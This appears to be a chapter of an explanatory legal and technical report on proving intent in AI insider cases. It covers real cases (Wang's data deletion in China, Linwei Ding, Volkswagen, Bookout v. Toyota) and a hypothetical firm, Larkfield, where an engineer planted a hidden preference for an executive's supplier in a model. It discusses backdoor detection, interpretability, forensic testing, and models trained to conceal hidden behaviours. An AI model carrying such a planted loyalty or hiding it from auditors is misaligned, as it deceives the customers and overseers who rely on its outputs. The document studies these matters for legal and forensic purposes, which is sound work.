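Wang joined a technology company in 2024 and worked in the department that used AI to make short dramas. The department kept its data on an older group of servers, cluster A. Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the department told its staff three times in a work chat to move everything to a new cluster, and said they would then lose permission to use cluster A. All the staff, including Wang, acknowledged the notices.

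At about 4 p.m. on 3 September, Wang signed in to cluster A with a password he had used before. He could not find his own department's folder. He then opened the AI games department's folder and tried to list its contents, but the system was slow to respond and he cancelled the request. Next he used full administrator rights to enter a command that deletes everything in the current folder without asking for confirmation, and then he went home.

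The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to Wang's computer and stopped it. It deleted 89 terabytes from the folder, which had held all the games department's development files, including several models the company had built and their training data. The company dismissed Wang on 4 September. The games department stopped all other work for almost 20 days and recovered most of the data. An audit put the cost at more than 160,000 yuan in wages and more than 40,000 yuan in computing power.

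After his arrest in November, Wang said that he had taken the notices to mean the company no longer used cluster A, and that he did not know other departments still had data there.

Prosecutors argued that Wang had deleted the folder to make room for a model he wanted to download for private work for an acquaintance surnamed Gao. They had searched a large number of chats and found conversations between the two, who worked in the same field and had met online. Wang had agreed to use the company's data and computing power to train models for Gao. Somebody who had lost a job after running a task on company machines came up in the chats. On the morning of the deletion, Wang and Gao discussed changes to a model, and Wang said he would get the code running first. A month later, he told Gao that the training had not helped much and wondered whether his next job would offer as many resources.

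In March 2026 the trial court accepted the prosecutors' whole case. It convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan (roughly $28,000). A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026.

The prosecutors also had to show that unreleased AI models fell within this offence. An outside specialist in cybercrime helped them argue that the system for training the models was a computer information system. The same article of China's Criminal Law covers altering or adding data as well as deleting it, so a prosecutor might be able to use it against somebody who tampered with a training batch.

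### What Wang's chats proved

Under Article 14 of China's Criminal Law, people act intentionally if they know that their act will cause harm and either want the harm or let it happen. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that Wang knew he was destroying something the company still needed, but not that he wanted to hurt the games department.

The chats are good evidence of motive because they explain why Wang might have wanted space on servers that his department had told him to leave. They also make it much less likely that he typed the command by accident. The story about the lost job suggests he knew that private work on company machines was forbidden.

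They are much weaker evidence that Wang knew the data were in use. An engineer who wanted space and honestly believed the company had abandoned the folder might well have done the same. None of the messages that 张 and 张 quote mentions the games department or its files.

Other facts bear more directly on what Wang knew. According to the published account, the notices concerned his own department's data, so they gave him little reason to think that every other department had left. He opened another team's folder, failed to see what was in it and deleted it. Prosecutors found that the cluster's chips had been running at full capacity before the deletion. A log showing that he had looked at the chip usage that afternoon would make it hard to believe that he thought the cluster was abandoned.

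Some of the evidence fits his story. He used his own computer, and nothing in the public account suggests he tried to hide what he did. Somebody who knew he was wiping a colleague's current work would expect the company to find him quickly, as it did. The 17 hours prove little, because he typed one command and it kept running after he left.

The public facts strongly suggest that Wang at least took a serious risk with other people's data. It is less clear whether they prove knowledge, though the courts presumably saw more evidence than the press reported. An American prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would want more direct evidence than the chats.

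Wang's deletion was also easy to see, and his colleagues noticed it within a day. Nobody could doubt what a deletion command does, so the dispute was about what the folder contained. At Larkfield, by contrast, Ilves knew what he had asked the agent to write, but he can dispute that he expected it to change the released model or wanted it to deceive anyone.

### Whom an insider meant to benefit

Some offences also require proof that the defendant meant to benefit a particular party. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of stealing trade secrets about AI computing and seven of economic espionage. Each espionage count required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

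Prosecutors relied largely on Ding's own documents. According to the Justice Department, he cited China's national AI policies in presentations to investors. In late 2023 he also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 and let the theft convictions stand. Ding had copied the files to his own account between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese government came mostly from later that year. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). He ruled that even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to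 make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing against the conviction.

The evidence of concealment had a similar weakness. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had a former intern swipe his badge at Google while he was in China, and that he lied to an investigator about having Google documents on his computer (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Swiping the badge hid his absence from the office, and the lie is good evidence that he knew he should not have the files, but neither shows that he meant to help a government.

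Prosecutors also told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The strength of such a pattern depends on how often he uploaded documents anyway. Suppose he did so on a quarter of working days, chosen at random. The chance of an upload in the three working days after any one request would be 58 per cent, so a single match would mean almost nothing. Five matches out of five would be more persuasive:

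1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58

(1 − 0.75³)⁵ ≈ 0.06

Larkfield's investigators could compare Ilves's work on the batch with his calls to Reeve in the same way, as long as they also count the calls on days when he didn't work on it. They should give most weight to evidence from before the run. If Reeve first offered Ilves money a month after the release, the offer might be a reward for something they had already agreed on, but it might also be the start of a new relationship.

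### Volkswagen and divided knowledge

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. The deception, which became public in the United States in September 2015, closely resembles a backdoor triggered by the test. Such software is strong evidence that somebody wanted to mislead the testers, but it does not show who knew about it.

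In a large company, each person may know only part of what the software does. One engineer can have a legitimate reason to make a car recognise a test stand, because the stability control might otherwise react when two wheels turn and the others stay still. A second engineer sets the exhaust treatment, and a manager approves the finished engine without knowing how the two settings interact. The prosecutor has to find people who knew enough to understand the deception.

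Two Volkswagen employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, pleaded guilty in the United States, so no jury there had to decide what they knew. Four former managers and engineers contested that question in their own cases in Braunschweig, Germany, in a trial that lasted almost four years. dpa-AFX's *Emotionale Schlussworte im Betrugsprozess zur Dieselaffäre* (2025) describes the trial as one side's word against the other's. Engineers who had allegedly proposed the software said they had raised concerns and warned of the consequences. Their superiors said that people had discussed problems but never anything illegal.

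The court convicted all four of fraud on 26 May 2025. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) lists their sentences. The former head of diesel engine development received four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months. A former department head received a suspended sentence of a year and ten months. The highest-ranking defendant, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's development board, received the lightest sentence, a suspended term of a year and three months.

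According to Claims Journal (2025), the judge cited what each defendant had done or could have done. The former head of drive electronics had attended a 2006 meeting where the scheme began. The former head of diesel development had held that post since 2007 and could easily have stopped the scheme. Another defendant cooperated early and was the first to admit to US authorities that the company had used the software.

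A defence lawyer called the judgment wrong and announced an appeal (dpa-AFX, *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager*, 2025). Searches up to early December 2026 found no report of a ruling on the appeal. At the time of the verdict, 31 other people were awaiting the outcome of four further criminal cases in Braunschweig (dpa-AFX, *Frühere VW-Manager wegen Dieselskandal zu Haft verurteilt*, 2025).

When someone learned of a deception can matter as much as whether they knew. Connor reports that prosecutors accuse Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, of knowing about the software by May 2014, long after the 2006 meeting. Winterkorn denies responsibility, and the court had suspended his case because of his health. A manager who learns of a deception years after it began did not design it, but may still commit fraud by continuing to sell the product.

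Knowledge at Larkfield could be divided in much the same way. A data engineer might know that the batch praised one firm, a tester might have noticed the odd rankings, and Reeve might know only that her firm was winning more contracts. The prosecutor cannot combine what they knew to convict any one of them. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court allowed a jury to combine employees' knowledge to decide what the bank knew, but that approach applies only to organisations. Investigators therefore need a list of the messages each person opened and the meetings each attended. A meeting invitation proves little unless someone can show that the person came and what people discussed there.

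### Wilful blindness

People who suspect the truth sometimes avoid confirming it so they can later deny knowing. American courts call this wilful blindness and can treat it as knowledge.

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company owned by Global-Tech, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the machine had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any US patents, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied SEB's.

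The Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both requirements. The Court rejected the lower court's weaker test, under which ignoring a known risk was enough. Lower courts now use the Supreme Court's test in criminal cases too. It is stricter than the *Model Penal Code*'s rule on deliberate ignorance, which does not mention deliberate steps.

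The doctrine would matter most at Larkfield if Ilves had simply told the agent to use the examples in the planning document, where Reeve had put her firm's name. Merely failing to read them would be careless, or perhaps reckless if he strongly suspected that Reeve was fixing the rankings. But if the agent had reported that the same firm won every example and offered to list them, and Ilves had told it to stop reporting on the contents, his instruction would look like a deliberate step to avoid learning the truth. The agent's session log would prove that he gave it.

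The prosecutor would still have to show that Ilves himself thought the fact highly likely, not just that a sensible engineer would have. Judges are careful when they explain wilful blindness to jurors because a jury could mistake it for permission to convict somebody who should have known better. Wilful blindness also does not replace proof of purpose. If Ilves is charged with joining a conspiracy with Reeve, his avoiding the details does not show that he agreed to anything.

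Wang's behaviour in Beijing would fit the American test poorly. He may have been reckless to delete files he had not seen, but he had first tried to list the folder's contents and gave up when the system was slow.

### A safety test or a product decision

Ilves's claim about a safety test should be taken seriously, because researchers do train hidden behaviours into models for that purpose, as Lamerton and Roger did. Telling their auditors what to look for would have spoiled part of the experiment. So hiding the change from Larkfield's testers would not by itself prove that Ilves was dishonest.

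But a real test needs somebody who knows the answer and can judge how well the auditors did. An honest tester would normally write a plan before the run, tell at least one responsible colleague and keep the model away from the people preparing the release. The tester would also have little reason to use a real firm, since an invented one would test the auditors just as well without risk to customers. If Ilves gave a colleague a hash of his plan before the run, and the plan still matches it, the defence would have excellent evidence, but a plan that nobody saw until after the city complained would be very weak evidence.

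Even if the test was real, it would not explain how the model reached customers. Investigators need to learn who chose the released checkpoint, and whether Ilves knew that it descended from his test. If a release manager picked it by mistake, Ilves may have been careless about labelling it, but he did not intend to deceive the city. He might have discovered the mistake later and kept quiet. Silence alone is usually not fraud unless he had a duty to speak, so the prosecutor would look for something more, such as a false answer when a colleague asked about the rankings.

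Calling the change a product decision is a riskier defence, because it concedes that Ilves wanted the model to favour Reeve's firm. He would argue that Larkfield was entitled to promote a partner, much as supermarkets sell the best shelf space. If it was a product decision, product staff should have a request, a contract and probably a price. The prosecutor would also ask why the change went in after review, when an approved feature could have gone through review.

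What Larkfield told its customers would matter even more. If its terms clearly said that some suppliers paid for better placement, there may have been no deception. If the company hid the arrangement, a manager's approval would not excuse an engineer who knew that buyers would lose money by trusting the rankings. But the approval would make a case against Larkfield easier, because Ilves would have been acting at least partly for the company's benefit.

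Ilves's earlier statements are a problem for both defences. He said that the batch was routine work and that he did not know the file had changed before he started the run. A prosecutor could ask why he did not mention a test or a partnership at the time. He might have been frightened or have promised to keep the test secret, so a changed story does not prove fraud. Investigators can reduce this uncertainty by interviewing him early and asking for a full explanation before they show him the logs. If he names a colleague who knew about the test, they can speak to that person before the two can agree on a story. If police have warned him of his right to remain silent and he uses it, the prosecutor generally cannot present his silence to the jury as a sign of guilt.

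Reeve may have told Ilves that the delivery firm was an approved partner. She was an executive, so he had some reason to believe her, and he may not have known that she owned part of the firm. Investigators would look for evidence that he knew, such as a message about her investment or an invitation to meet her business partners. If they find none, and no sign that he was paid or promised anything, a jury could reasonably believe that he thought he was doing his job. The prosecutor could still charge Reeve with the fraud, because federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a crime as if they had committed it themselves.

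## Presenting expert testimony on model behaviour

Jurors can read Ilves's messages and decide what they meant, but they can't inspect a checkpoint, so each side will call experts to explain what Larkfield's model does and why. The judge first has to decide which of those opinions the jury may hear.

### What an expert may say

A lawyer could ask the prosecutor's expert whether the model favours Reeve's firm, what caused the preference, and whether it could have arisen by accident. The last answer can easily turn into a claim about what Ilves intended. The expert can explain how accidental preferences arise, describe the test for each kind of accident, and say that none of them fits the results, but would go too far by adding that Ilves must therefore have planned it.

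In a federal criminal trial, an expert may generally give an opinion on an issue that the jury has to decide, but Federal Rule of Evidence 704(b) forbids the expert from saying whether the defendant had the mental state that the offence requires. Congress created this exception in 1984, after psychiatrists contradicted one another at the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan.

The exception is narrower than it sounds. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), border officers found more than 54 pounds of methamphetamine in Delilah Diaz's car, and she said she did not know it was there. A federal agent testified that most couriers know they are carrying drugs. The Supreme Court allowed the testimony 6–3 because the agent had not said that Diaz herself knew.

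There is no body of known cases from which an expert could say whether most engineers who prepare a batch like Ilves's know what it will do. A prosecutor would therefore be safer asking what Ilves could have found out. The expert could say, for example, that a routine comparison of rankings before and after the run would have revealed the shift in a few minutes.

Rule 704(b) does not apply to the city's civil claim, and states can choose not to adopt it. Pennsylvania left it out as inconsistent with state law, according to Pennsylvania Code's *Rule 704. Opinion on an Ultimate Issue*. Even so, an expert on models has no special knowledge of what an engineer was thinking. A federal judge in New York gave much the same reason in 2004 when excluding expert opinions about a drug company's motives in litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin. Jurors can interpret a message from Reeve to Ilves as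 well as a machine-learning researcher can.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether an expert may testify at all. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party calling the expert must satisfy the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
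3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rules committee added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature, 2024), written by the committee's reporter, explains that some lower courts had let juries weigh testimony based on unreliable methods when they should have excluded it. The committee also changed the fourth requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. It advises forensic experts in its notes not to claim complete certainty if their method is subjective and could be wrong. Larkfield's expert should therefore say that the batch raised the firm's chance of coming first by about eight percentage points in five repeated runs, and give the margin of error.

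Courts judge the reliability of expert testimony starting from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court listed five factors: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. A method does not have to satisfy all five. The table applies the factors to the main kinds of evidence about a model.

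| Evidence | How it does on the factors | Strongest objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Anyone with the checkpoint can repeat them, and experts can measure the error rate on the model itself | The expert chose prompts that gave the desired answer | A protocol fixed in advance, the same test on many other firms, and a rerun by the defence |
| Data tracing | Researchers have published many methods, but these often disagree and no standard says which to use | The known error rates come from much smaller models with planted examples | A trial on a copy of Larkfield's model with planted examples, then retraining |
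| Interpretability | Experts can test a claim by changing the model's activations, but there are few agreed standards | Another expert using a different tool might find nothing | A second team, a different tool and the same effect on the rankings |
| Retraining | It is a controlled experiment, which scientists in every field accept | The repeated run differs from the one that produced the released model | A control run with the original batch that brings the preference back, and several random seeds |

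Experts can measure the error rate of a behavioural test on the very model at issue, which is often impossible with forensic methods. Suppose their protocol tests at the 5 per cent level, and they rerun it in full for 200 other delivery firms. This takes 96,000 requests if each firm needs 240 pairs. If the model has no preferences among those firms, the experts should get about ten false positives. If they get 40 positives, either the test is faulty or the model has many odd preferences that nobody planted, and either explanation would help Ilves.

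A published error rate for data tracing may depend on how many of the top-ranked training examples the expert counts. Li and colleagues tested LESS, one of the older methods, on a version of Llama-2 trained on some harmful examples. The harmful examples made up 90 per cent of the ten that LESS ranked highest, but only 24 per cent of the top 250, and an expert could truthfully quote either figure. Li and colleagues had to plant the harmful examples themselves, because nobody knows which examples in real training data caused a given behaviour. Larkfield's experts could similarly train a copy of its model on planted examples praising an invented firm, and report how many of them the method finds.

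Without such a trial, a judge might find "too great an analytical gap", as the Supreme Court put it in a 1997 case, between small experimental models and one with 400 billion weights. The expert could avoid that problem by basing the causation claim on the retraining.

The choice of tool matters even more for interpretability. Antoun and colleagues trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer of the same model, using the same mix of text. The best feature from one kind made the model switch to French on 95 per cent of clean prompts, while the best feature from the other did so on only 2 per cent. They also tried a model with 24 billion weights but could not reliably train the autoencoders on it, and Larkfield's model is almost 17 times larger. An expert who tried several tools should tell the court about all of them, including those that found nothing.

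For a backdoor scanner, the error rate that matters most is how often it flags a clean model. To support a claim that this is below 1 per cent, an expert would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, because a scanner with a 1 per cent rate would still pass that test about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Nobody has 300 models of Larkfield's size that are known to be clean. The expert should therefore present a scanner's result as the reason for running a behavioural test, and rely on that test in court.

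According to the committee's notes in the U.S. Code, judges also consider whether an expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. One court excluded an expert who had not considered other likely causes. Another held that once the expert had reasonably ruled out the obvious causes, the jury could weigh the remaining possibilities. Ruling out accidents and outside poisoning can therefore determine whether the jury hears the expert at all. Another factor is whether the expert developed the method for research or only for the lawsuit, which favours published techniques.

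According to the same notes, judges rarely reject expert testimony, and a party has to show that an opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. A judge would probably admit well-run behavioural tests and retraining. A judge seems more likely to exclude data tracing and interpretability if they are the only evidence of causation than if they help explain a result that retraining has confirmed.

### AI tools and proposed Rule 707

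Larkfield's investigators will probably use AI tools to grade answers, search training data or question the model. If an expert relies on such a tool, the judge can examine it under Rule 702. The difficulty arises when a witness without expertise presents the tool's output. For example, Larkfield's security manager might run an AI auditor, print a report naming Reeve as the beneficiary, and read it to the jury.

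Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, acknowledges in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button". The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a more extreme example in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

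Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a first version for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. That version covered all "machine-generated" evidence, and most commenters considered it too broad.

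On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but it prepared a narrower draft limited to artificial intelligence. Under the draft, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

This draft would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule at all. It met in Boston on 15 October (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges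 Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is not in force and may never be.

If a court did apply the draft, the security manager's report would probably fail. In the draft note, Furman tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party and independent testers can access the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, studies showing a low error rate might be enough. The auditing agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments would not meet that standard, because in ordinary conversation it found the hidden behaviour only about a third of the time.

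The draft probably would not cover the rankings that Larkfield's model gave the city, because the prosecutor would offer them as evidence of what the model produced, not as a sound opinion about delivery firms.

Experts should also be careful about letting AI write their reports, because its mistakes would embarrass them, especially if they are testifying about a model's reliability. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception, because it cited articles that GPT-4o had invented. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert's use of ChatGPT to help create a report backfired at trial.

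### When the model says it is loyal

Suppose a tester asks Larkfield's model whose interests it serves, and it answers that Larkfield trained it to help Reeve. Jurors might mistake this for a confession. A person's confession is persuasive because the person remembers what happened and usually has a reason to keep quiet. The model has no memory of Ilves's decision, and it might have given the same answer about any name the tester suggested. Lamerton and Roger found that leading questions can make even an ordinary model look loyal.

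What a model says about itself may be informative. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose risky gambles, using examples that never described this habit. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. An expert should therefore test such statements like any other output, rather than accept or dismiss them.

The expert could ask the same question about 100 other firms, and also put all the questions to the checkpoint from before the procurement run. If the released model's answers express loyalty to Reeve's firm 40 per cent of the time and to the other firms 38 per cent of the time, they are not evidence of a special loyalty to Reeve's firm. If the figure for the other firms is 2 per cent, something has linked Reeve's firm with loyalty, though that could be press coverage of the scandal. The expert should therefore use the preserved checkpoint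 and turn off web search.

Investigators can check the details in some of the model's statements. For example, the model might produce an odd sentence praising Reeve's firm, and investigators might later find the same sentence in a backup of the deleted batch. The match would be good evidence that the model had trained on that text, even if nobody trusted the model's account of itself. The model's denials need the same caution, since researchers have trained models to conceal their hidden behaviours.

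The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating another person's out-of-court statement to prove that it was true. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements, which would let judges use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit. For now, Ilves's lawyers could ask the judge to exclude the supposed confession under Rule 403, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof.

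### Getting access to the model

Experts on both sides need the weights, the training data and enough computing power to use them, but Larkfield will want to keep its trade secrets from competitors. Courts usually resolve this conflict with a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may copy. The order might allow access to outside lawyers and approved experts but exclude anyone who works for a rival AI company.

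Copyright suits against AI developers show how opposing parties can inspect training data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the authors suing the company agreed in 2024 to inspect its data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. They could not bring phones or recording devices. In the *New York Times* suit, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could search the data.

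In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the experts' work on one of those machines. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without its original folders and file names, and the experts had to redo a lot of work. At Larkfield, the independent custodian should run the inspection room and back up the experts' work.

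Ilves's experts would need computing hardware as well as a room for reading documents, because Larkfield's model is so large that it needs several AI chips just to answer a prompt. Repeating the procurement run would occupy 64 chips for about 13 hours. The protective order should specify the hardware, the time available, and whether the experts may examine activations and retrain the model. It should also stop Larkfield's staff from reading the prompts that Ilves's experts try, because those would reveal the defence's strategy.

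Under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the government must, on request, let Ilves's lawyers inspect and copy data or objects it holds if they are material to the defence or the government plans to use them at trial. The government must also disclose the results of relevant tests, and its experts' opinions with the reasons for them. The judge can restrict access for good cause, for example by requiring the defence to work in the inspection room.

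But Rule 16 covers only what is in the government's possession, custody or control. If Larkfield keeps the weights and sends prosecutors only its test results, Ilves may have no right to the weights under this rule. The defence could ask for a subpoena under Rule 17. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), it would have to show that the material is relevant, admissible and specifically identified. A list of checkpoint hashes would help Ilves's lawyers meet the last requirement. A careful prosecutor would obtain a full copy of the weights early, so that both sides can test the same files.

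Courts have already weighed trade secrets against a defendant's right to test software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors in a murder case to give the defence the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, under a protective order. The developer had pointed to studies validating the program, but the court wanted the defence to examine it independently. Ilves could make a similar argument if Larkfield offered him only its own test reports.

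### If the company refuses to release the weights

In the city's lawsuit against Larkfield, the judge could order the company to provide the weights. US courts protect trade secrets, but they don't give companies an absolute right to withhold them as evidence. If Larkfield disobeyed, the judge could treat the hidden behaviour as proved, stop the company from presenting its own tests, or enter judgment for the city. If the city sued only Ilves and Reeve, Larkfield would not be a party to the case, so the city would need to subpoena it. A court could hold the company in contempt if it refused to comply.

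Prosecutors have stronger tools, including grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. They may hesitate to use these against a company that is also a victim and a source of witnesses. But the judge might exclude Larkfield's results if prosecutors rely on them and the defence cannot check them.

Something similar happened in *United States v. Michaud*. In 2015 the FBI took over a website for sharing child abuse images and used hacking software to identify its visitors. The FBI said Jay Michaud was one of them. His lawyers asked for the software's full code. The judge agreed that the code was material to the defence but did not force the government to reveal it. Instead, in May 2016, the judge excluded the evidence the software had produced. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year. Several judges in other cases from the same operation refused similar requests, so a defendant cannot count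 on this outcome.

The judge could also compromise by appointing a neutral expert to run both sides' tests. Alternatively, Larkfield could let the experts send requests to the model without giving them the weights. That would be enough for behavioural tests if the custodian confirmed which checkpoint produced the responses. It would not allow independent retraining, so a prosecutor who needs to prove causation should not settle for it.

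### What the jury heard in Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control as she left an Oklahoma highway. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota. At the trial in October 2013, their lawyers had to explain to a jury how software might have held the throttle open.

Michael Barr, a software engineer, studied Toyota's source code in a guarded room in Maryland. He told the jury that the car's computer divided its work into tasks, and that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of them while the engine kept running. Witnesses called this task "Task X" to protect Toyota's secrets. Barr described tests in which engineers stopped the task on purpose and the car lost control of its throttle.

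Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had not seen the source code. He explained how engineers normally design software that people's lives depend on, and how Toyota's methods fell short. Jurors could follow the argument without reading any code.

But the experts could not show that Task X had stopped in Bookout's car, because such a fault leaves no lasting record. A 2011 NASA study for the US government had also found no electronic cause for this kind of runaway acceleration. Toyota blamed the driver, but the plaintiffs pointed to long skid marks, which suggested that Bookout had pulled the parking brake. The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Earlier that month, a federal judge in California had let Barr testify in another Camry case even though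 Barr could not identify the exact fault behind that crash.

Larkfield's experts could make a stronger case on causation, because they can load the checkpoint that served the city and reproduce the rankings. They would find it harder to explain the mechanism, because nobody can identify the part of a 400-billion-weight model that makes it favour a delivery firm, whereas Barr could point to particular code and to published rules for writing it. Bookout's lawyers also had to prove only that the software was defective and caused the crash, not that a programmer intended the car to speed up.

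An expert at Ilves's trial could start with a demonstration as simple as Barr's. The expert would show a set of bids and the model's ranking on screen, then the same bids with only the firm's name changed and the new ranking. A live demonstration might fail by chance, so the expert would be safer showing a recorded one and explaining how they chose it. The expert should then give the totals for all the bids, including those in which the name made no difference.

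## Requiring training records that show tampering

The expert's demonstration, like most of the case against Ilves, depends on files that Larkfield happened to keep and that its own administrators could have altered before anyone copied them. A tamper-evident record would have avoided much of this doubt, because it lets outsiders detect any later change. The cryptography is decades old and costs very little. Making sure the entries were true in the first place is much harder.

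### Building the record

The system first hashes all of a training run's inputs and outputs: each data file, the code, the settings and each saved checkpoint. Ordinary logs are not enough because, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out, people can rewrite them without leaving evidence.

Whether training records reveal tampering depends partly on what the system hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that hashes a list of document IDs. If an ID is only a name, an insider could rewrite the document without changing its ID or the hash. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), the hash covers each audio sample's ID, label and file contents, so changing even one label changes the hash.

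The system then joins the hashes in a tree. Suppose a run has only four items: the procurement batch, the code, the settings and the starting checkpoint. Call their hashes A, B, C and D.

AB = hash(A, B)

CD = hash(C, D)

top = hash(AB, CD)

The top hash depends on every file. To prove that the batch belongs to the record, Larkfield hands over the batch, B and CD. Anyone can hash the batch to get A, combine it with B to get AB, combine that with CD, and check that the result equals the top hash. Four files need a proof of two hashes, and each doubling of the number of files adds only one more. With 1,048,576 files:

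1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the proof needs 20 hashes

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A full list of the hashes would take about 34 megabytes. The short proof also lets Larkfield show the city one file without handing over the others. An outsider can sometimes work out the contents of a small file from its hash. A settings file, for example, may have only a few thousand plausible versions, and an outsider could hash each of them until one matched. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

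A run produces new entries for days or weeks, so the system also links them in order. In the ledger from *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, the hash of each entry includes the hash before it:

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ joined to entry t)

Anyone who removes or reorders an entry changes every hash that follows.

The people responsible then sign the records digitally. Each signature requires a private key that only the signer should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Whoever adds data should sign its hash, the reviewer should sign the hash of the exact version they read, and whoever starts the run should sign the top hash of its inputs. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that produces a signed list of a model's ingredients, uses a single key that belongs to the platform. Its signature would show that the company's system made the record, but would not help a court tell Ilves's actions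 from Reeve's.

Finally, the system sends the top hash to a party outside Larkfield, which records the time and keeps a copy. This could be a commercial timestamping service, a regulator or a public log. Certificate Transparency already does something similar for the certificates that identify websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), it protects billions of them and lets outsiders check that nobody has split the log into conflicting versions. Without that check, a company could show one history to its auditor and another to a court.

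The outside copy is essential because an administrator who controls the whole record can change a file, recalculate every hash above it and produce a new tree that looks valid. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore makes its guarantee conditional on sending the top hashes elsewhere. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log with no outside witness and calls it a local evidence mechanism.

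How often a company sends out its top hash also matters. Ilves's account uploaded the 800 conversations at 9.42 p.m. If Larkfield sent out its top hash only at midnight, an administrator would have more than two hours to rewrite the evening's entries. Sending one every minute would cut that time to about a minute, and the hashes would take up only 46 kilobytes a day.

### What the record would reveal and what it would miss

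Suppose Ilves replaces the batch with a harmless version after the city complains. The new file has a different hash, so AB changes, and the top hash no longer matches the copy the outside party has held since the run. Resetting the file's modification date, as somebody allegedly did at ByteDance, would not help Ilves, because the relevant date comes from the outside party.

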